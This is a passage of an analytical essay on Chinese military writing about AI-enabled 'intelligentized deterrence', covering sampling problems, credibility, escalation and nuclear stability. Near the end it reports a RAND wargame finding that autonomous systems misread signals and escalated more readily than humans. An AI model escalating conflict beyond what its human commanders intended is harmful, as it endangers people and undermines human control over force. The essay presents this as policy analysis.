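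Gregory Allen, who wrote the 2019 CNAS report *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, argued in an interview carried by The Verge Today that the longer countries go without settling norms of conflict for autonomous systems, the greater the risk of "unintentional escalation". Troops facing an automated response might not know whether a human commander had decided on it. Under the PLA's theory of weishe, the opponent must receive an accurate message, and this uncertainty would make the message hard to read.

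The Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank, reports that some Chinese experts think AI-assisted cyberattacks could disrupt nuclear infrastructure and increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. The foundation also thinks that China's move towards launch on warning, firing before an incoming strike lands, gives Beijing more reason to use AI on early-warning data. Chinese experts disagree about how far AI-enabled conventional weapons threaten China's nuclear forces.

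### Plans, imitation or advocacy?

Outside analysts disagree about what this writing is evidence of. One view is that it indicates what the PLA intends to do. One piece of evidence for this view is that Xi Jinping had already called for faster military intelligentization at the Party Congress of October 2017, two years before the white paper, as Bresnick notes. (Takagi wrongly says the concept was absent from that Congress.) PLA purchases also support this view. Stokes cites a CSET analysis of 343 equipment contracts that found AI spending in seven areas, including autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare, command and control, and target recognition.

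This evidence supports a plan to use AI in combat and logistics. But Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications discussed faster decisions and coordination among many unmanned systems only as concepts, with no publicised results. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) is an earlier survey of Chinese articles on the concept, written for CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy. It found that the PLA had not yet reached an official consensus on AI's basic attributes and would struggle to write operational doctrine without one.

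Wang Ronghui, formerly associated with the PLA's armoured forces academy, accepts that human-machine teams fight more efficiently but argues that victory requires human initiative and creativity. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, treats this view as part of an unfinished argument inside the PLA over how far to use AI.

Chinese writers may largely be reacting to the United States. CNA (2026) found that Chinese analysts of kill chains often describe the capabilities China needs relative to American ones and closely follow American concepts, including Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to connect sensors and weapons across the services. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a content analysis of 140 Chinese academic articles, likewise concludes that the United States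 has a "central and unique role" in shaping Chinese views. Noon, in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, leaves open whether China is close to a military revolution or is only following American approaches since the Cold War.

A borrowed idea can still be dangerous. CNA finds that Chinese writers imply that China must be able to complete its kill chain faster than the United States can. A military that studies its main rival would probably write this way whether or not it had original ideas. But the American influence weakens the assumption that a Chinese term must express a distinctively Chinese strategy.

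There is direct evidence for the third explanation, advocacy. CSET found in 2020 that Chinese experts often cite the gap with the United States to justify more research and investment. In a clear example from Bresnick's material, the author who complained most fully about China's weak sensors was vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, and the same article called for an industrial policy to fund sensor companies. The complaint may well be true, but its author had an interest in making it.

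These explanations can all apply to the same article. An engineer might adopt an American idea to win funding, and a PLA unit might later buy the result. Procurement gives some check on whether this is happening for AI in kill chains. None of these studies offers a similar check for intelligentized deterrence, so advocacy or commentary explains the term at least as plausibly as planning does.

### What a sample of articles can show

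In the 2020 CSET study, Fedasiuk defends reading such articles because the alternatives also have problems. High-level plans are poor indicators of how AI development is going in practice, and critics can dismiss official statements as "cheap talk", meaning claims that have no consequences for whoever makes them. Officers and engineers who work on the technology write in more detail about what it does and where it fails.

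Bresnick adds that these writers have little reason to mislead foreigners about particular technologies, because they write in Chinese for other Chinese experts. But Bresnick makes no claim about their influence. Many are outside the PLA, those inside may not know about the latest work, and those who do know are unlikely to be free to publish it. Censors can also remove articles, and writers can soften their own criticism. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick counted recommendations for future work as evidence of present shortcomings. That is reasonable for many articles, but it will overstate the problem when an author mainly wants funding.

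Bresnick began with 130 relevant articles and focused on the 59 (45%) that discussed barriers to military AI. Twenty of these came from authors affiliated with the PLA, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities, while the rest had other or unknown affiliations. Most of the experts in this group thought the United States was ahead, but they may not represent Chinese experts as a whole, because people who write about obstacles are probably more pessimistic than those who don't.

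The studies' disagreement over escalation probably has a similar cause. Wang and colleagues found little PLA writing on escalation risks and suggested that this might be a blind spot. Yet Takagi found PLA Daily contributors warning that unmanned weapons could start a war unintentionally, or that fighting could move faster than political decisions. Bresnick's searches paired AI with "strategic stability" and "deterrence", so they were likely to find writers who worry about both. Many of the RAND group's 16 journals are technical, with titles such as *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, and would be unlikely to publish an essay on crisis management.

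The RAND group recognises some of this and lists possible reasons for the silence, including a lack of interest, the restriction of sensitive topics to internal journals, and a belief that civilians should handle them. It also defends its sample by arguing that the research directions match the PLA's stated goals. This is a weak test, because researchers who want approval or funding have an incentive to write about official priorities.

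The search terms also limit what these studies can show about intelligentized deterrence. Bresnick searched for titles and abstracts containing both 威慑 (deterrence) and 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). The phrase 智能化威慑 contains the first term but not the second, so the search would have missed an article that used the phrase without also including 人工智能. Such an article would be unusual, but a search can easily miss a new term that only a few people use.

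Procurement records avoid some of these problems, because a unit that asks for bids is preparing to spend money. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for command, intelligence, cyber and targeting technology. These requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants to buy than theory articles are. They are less useful as evidence of motives, since a unit requesting a targeting system would not normally explain whether it also hopes to deter anyone with the system.

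## Is it a separate kind of deterrence, and would it work?

The fullest Chinese argument against a separate type of deterrence comes from Jia and Wang Dong, who call AI an "enabler" (赋能器). They see it as a branch of information technology that improves the sensors, weapons and networks of informatized warfare without starting a new age of war the way gunpowder, machinery and the computer did. They describe the result as "informatization plus specialised intelligence".

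### An ingredient or a type?

Jia and Wang Dong start from how conventional deterrence works today. A modern force is a network in which a few nodes, such as command centres, air bases, radar stations and aircraft carriers, matter far more than the rest. They argue that China and the United States can each destroy enough of the other's key nodes in the western Pacific to stop its forces from working as a system, and that both hold back because they expect this loss.

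Drone swarms make these nodes easier for both sides to hit, so on this account AI enlarges a threat that already exists. Both sides still need the nodes, because a swarm has neither the reach of a carrier group nor the power of a large ground radar.

The argument is qualitative and does not fully account for a first strike. Nuclear strategists usually consider deterrence stable when each side's retaliatory weapons can survive one. But a conventional force needs its key nodes to retaliate, so the side that strikes first might escape much of the retaliation. As a partial remedy, Jia and Wang Dong suggest that future swarms without a central command might survive the collapse of the rest of the force and attack whatever targets remain, including civilian infrastructure. They present this only as a long-term possibility.

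No Chinese text makes an equally developed case for a new type, but one can build a fair case from the 2020 textbook, which treats space and information deterrence as separate types. The textbook also doesn't sort its types by a single rule. Nuclear deterrence is named after a weapon, space deterrence after a place, and people's war deterrence after a way of fighting, so AI would not have to be a weapon to qualify.

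A supporter could then point to something the five existing types lack. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, notes that a state could openly switch a weapon to autonomous operation. If the opponent crossed a preset line, the weapon would attack without a further human decision, so the threat would no longer depend on a leader's willingness to carry it out during the crisis. A supporter could also cite the surviving swarms that Jia and Wang Dong imagine, since no conventional force now offers a dependable second strike of that kind.

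Space deterrence and information deterrence are weaker precedents than they seem, though, because they threaten particular targets, namely satellites and computer networks. AI has no targets of its own, and an AI-guided missile, for example, threatens the same ship as any other missile.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, objects to the "hype" about AI on similar grounds, arguing that AI is not a military capability in itself and is more like electricity than like nuclear weapons. Huang, who is far more alarmed than Jia and Wang Dong, also compares smart weapons to an engine or electricity rather than to a tank or an aircraft. Lonergan and Huang both cite the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, so they did not reach the comparison independently. Electricity is not classed as a type of deterrence, even though all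 modern deterrents depend on it.

Automatic retaliation is not new either. Huang recalls that the Soviet Union considered a system that would launch nuclear missiles by itself if its computers lost contact with the leadership after an attack. Chinese military writers are also less willing to accept automatic retaliation than any other feature, since Yuan Yun's group and Hao Fei's both want people to make such decisions. Without it, little separates intelligentized deterrence from the existing types, so for now it is better described as an ingredient of them than as a separate kind. A force of swarms that could retaliate after its command had been destroyed would be a good reason to reconsider.

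American research gives this view some support. *Disrupting Deterrence* (Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US Air Force, examines eight emerging technologies, including AI-based decision support and unmanned systems. It finds that a single technology typically enables a failure of deterrence but doesn't cause it. It treats combinations as a greater concern, because they might let an aggressor attack many parts of a society at once and believe it could paralyse the defender for long enough to take what it wanted. It sees a realistic threat to the effectiveness of American deterrence mainly over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, the same areas where Ni Yongjie wanted the PLA to exercise. The study was completed in September 2020, and it acknowledges that no assessment of such a complex causal question can be definitive.

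### Can a government show software to an opponent?

How theorists classify a threat does not affect whether it deters an opponent. Under the textbook's formula, the opponent has to see strength and determination, and the message has to reach it. Strength is already hard to show, because much of what makes an autonomous weapon dangerous is invisible, whereas anyone with a good radar can judge a missile test.

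Sacks illustrates the problem with a naval blockade. One state enforces the blockade with autonomous weapons programmed to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. A rival approaches with crewed ships. The outcome depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the rival believes they do.

| | The rival is convinced | The rival is not convinced |
| --- | --- | --- |
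| The weapons are predictable | "Tripwire deterrence": both sides know the line and what follows from crossing it | "Single-side uncertainty": the rival has to guess |
| The weapons are not predictable | "Tripwire bluff": the threat works until the rival finds out | "Brinkmanship deterrence": neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of the four and therefore recommends testing such weapons publicly. A public test may also lead the rival to suspect that the tester is hiding something better. But Sacks acknowledges that the test gives foreign intelligence services material to study.

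Sacks's advice also conflicts with Chinese practice, because following it would require the PLA to give up some of the ambiguity it values. The 2020 textbook calls for keeping some displays vague, and Sacks cites a 2013 work from the PLA's Academy of Military Science that recommends unpredictability to strengthen deterrence.

Even an open test might not convince anyone. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of how American military AI affects strategic stability between the US and China, explain why inspectors would struggle to verify AI weapons. Developers can hide the relevant software in ordinary computing facilities and change it quickly, and even inspectors with full access might not understand it. Ding and Jiang are writing about arms control, where inspectors want proof that a weapon lacks a capability, but a government making a threat has the same difficulty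 proving that its weapon has one.

Even if a government demonstrates a swarm without handing over its code, foreign sensors would record how the drones fly, communicate and react when some of them fail, which helps engineers design jammers and decoys. The developer can then update the software, but the opponent will not have seen the updated swarm perform. A government can probably show numbers, range and explosive power safely. Proving that the swarm makes good decisions under jamming, the part of the threat that depends on AI, will be much harder.

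### Do machines show more resolve than crews, or less?

Sacks expects governments to face lower political barriers to military action when they risk machines instead of crews, which would make their threats more believable. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, in a PLA Daily article of 7 May 2020 on the dangers of military AI, also think that cheap swarms and low casualties will greatly lower the threshold for war. Huang makes the same point about Western governments, which Huang thinks have held back from some wars because of the expected losses.

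The counterargument is that a signal convinces because sending it takes substantial resources. Sacks borrows the political scientist James Fearon's idea of "sinking costs", in which a state shows resolve by committing resources in advance, for example by stationing troops abroad. In 1961 the United States sent an army brigade to West Berlin. The brigade could hardly have defeated a Soviet invasion, but an attack on it would have made American intervention all but certain. Deploying drones would not commit the United States or China in the same way.

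Huang offers a rare comparison of real incidents. In 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone. Huang observes that the 2001 collision caused a much greater diplomatic shock, and expects the United States to send more unmanned craft into the South China Sea as a result. The incidents suggest that losing a machine puts little pressure on a government to respond, which would leave its rival freer to shoot the machine down. However, two incidents cannot establish a rule, and these differed in more than the presence of a crew.

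Unmanned systems therefore suit some threats better than others. Jia and Wang Dong point out that a fighter pilot needs about five years of training, whereas an army can copy trained software onto each replacement drone. A state with large stocks of drones can credibly threaten to keep fighting after heavy losses, which helps deterrence by denial. But drones do less than soldiers would to persuade an opponent that doubts the state cares enough to fight at all.

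### Does speed leave time to back down?

A threat works only if the opponent expects to be better off complying, a point Lonergan takes from Schelling and applies to AI. AI's speed and autonomy may make punishment more credible because the opponent has less chance of stopping it. They may also undermine reassurance, because the opponent cannot be sure that anyone will halt the attack if it complies.

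A small addition to the earlier example, in which the opponent weighs its gain B against p × C, makes the difference visible. Let q be the chance that the punishment comes even if the opponent holds back. It now acts when

B > (p − q) × C

With a gain of 10, a loss of 40 and p at 0.3, the opponent holds back if q is zero, because 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is more than the gain. If it sees a 0.1 chance that the machines will attack anyway, the result falls to (0.3 − 0.1) × 40 = 8, and it acts. It does so because holding back has become less safe, even though the threat is no weaker.

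Ding and Jiang report that a team at Carnegie Mellon University used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut a decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. No government could consult its allies and call off an operation in 20 seconds. But Ding and Jiang also want China to improve its own warning and command systems with AI, because faster analysis would give leaders more time to decide. These claims can both be true, because an army that processes a warning in seconds may use the time it saves to check the warning, or it may simply fire sooner. Which it does depends more on its procedures than on its software.

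### Escalation and nuclear weapons

Xu and Yang Lei describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. No major power dares to fall behind, so armies will adopt systems they know to be unreliable. Several AI systems on one battlefield can also interact in ways nobody planned. Xu and Yang Lei also fear that an opponent may mistake a reconnaissance drone for an attack, because the same craft can often do both jobs. The article argues from the nature of the technology and gives no cases. It is notably gloomy for a piece in the PLA's own newspaper.

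Huang argues that if AI can combine data from satellites, drones and radar to find hidden missiles, the leading state may believe it can destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal, and may threaten to do so to win concessions. Huang uses Russia, whose conventional forces were declining relative to the West's, as an example of how the losing side may be tempted to use tactical nuclear weapons. Small nuclear powers might fire early or pass weapons to others before an enemy could disarm them.

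Jia and Wang Dong answer the first part by pointing to physical limits. AI can only process signals that a sensor has picked up. Conventionally armed drones cannot break open a hardened silo, and they would struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in the mountains of a large country or every missile submarine at sea. Drones also cannot intercept a warhead in the middle or final part of its flight. Enough weapons would survive to retaliate, so nobody would gain by striking first.

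Their 2020 view that AI suits only tasks with clear rules is outdated, but their points about silos and oceans still hold, so this reply remains strong for the great powers. It doesn't cover small nuclear states with little territory in which to hide weapons. They largely agree with Huang about the losing side's temptation, warning that a state in conventional decline might gamble on its nuclear advantage.

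The untraceable attacks that worry Liu and Li are plausible in cyberspace or with a few drones. An untraceable strike large enough to disarm a nuclear power is much less plausible, because very few states could attempt one. Liu and Li also argue that competition in new technology is "winner takes all", which pushes every rival to develop more of it. For this they rely on other Chinese scholars, one of whom was summarising a RAND report, so part of the argument is American in origin.

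Ding and Jiang blame the United States. In their view, American AI encourages an arms race and makes a first strike more tempting by improving American bombers, missile defences and the search for Chinese launchers. They say China has to respond, and that its newer missiles are part of that response.

Ding and Jiang's reasoning depends on the balance between attack and defence, a concept that Jia and Wang Dong dismiss as out of date. A more basic difference is that Jia and Wang Dong ask whether Chinese missiles would survive, while Ding and Jiang need only show that Chinese leaders might fear they would not. Jia and Wang Dong partly concede that perception matters, quoting a warning by Zhao Tong and Li Bin that American underwater drones sent to hunt China's attack submarines could look like a threat to its missile submarines as well.

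Ding and Jiang explain how one side's AI provokes the other, then urge China to raise its own "intelligentized combat" ability to offset American advantages. By their own logic, Washington would respond in turn. One could defend part of the advice, because better warning systems make a surprise attack less attractive without threatening anyone, but that defence does not cover new strike weapons. Ding and Jiang also propose restraints, including human control of nuclear launches, a promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear systems, better hotlines and an end to launch on warning.

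### Evidence from wars and experiments

Most of these claims rest on reasoning alone. Sacks's blockade is a thought experiment, and Lonergan presents the effects of speed and autonomy as propositions for researchers to test. Huang says that the use of AI in nuclear war has never gone beyond theory, experiments and early deployment.

The available experiments mostly measure fighting ability. Jia and Wang Dong cite a 2020 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which an AI system beat an experienced US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The result is good evidence that software could fly and shoot in a simulator, but it doesn't directly show whether a government would give in to a threat.

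Sacks cites a 2020 RAND wargame study for the finding that autonomous systems interpreted signals less well than humans and were more likely to escalate. Sacks adds that developers often program such systems to decide fast and exploit openings, so the result partly reflects design choices that an army could change. The study also predates today's language models, so it is a poor guide to how well software can now interpret signals.

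Liu and Li use the war in Ukraine to argue that AI can help a weaker state hold off a stronger one, for example by identifying Russian commanders for precise strikes. Ukraine also had Western weapons, intelligence and satellite links, so the war does not show how much AI helped on its own. The war is also evidence about defence after an invasion has begun, rather than about deterring one. Future attackers may draw lessons from Ukraine's resistance, but Liu and Li do not show that it has yet deterred any government.

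Ding and Jiang cite reporting from the war in Gaza on Lavender, an Israeli system that used AI to pick out suspected militants as targets. Its operators said they added almost nothing beyond their approval and treated the system's output as if it were a human decision. Ding and Jiang infer that nuclear commanders under time pressure might defer to software in the same way. Commanders have far more reason to doubt a machine when launching nuclear weapons than when choosing targets for air strikes, but the reporting weakens any assurance that rests only on a human giving the final approval.
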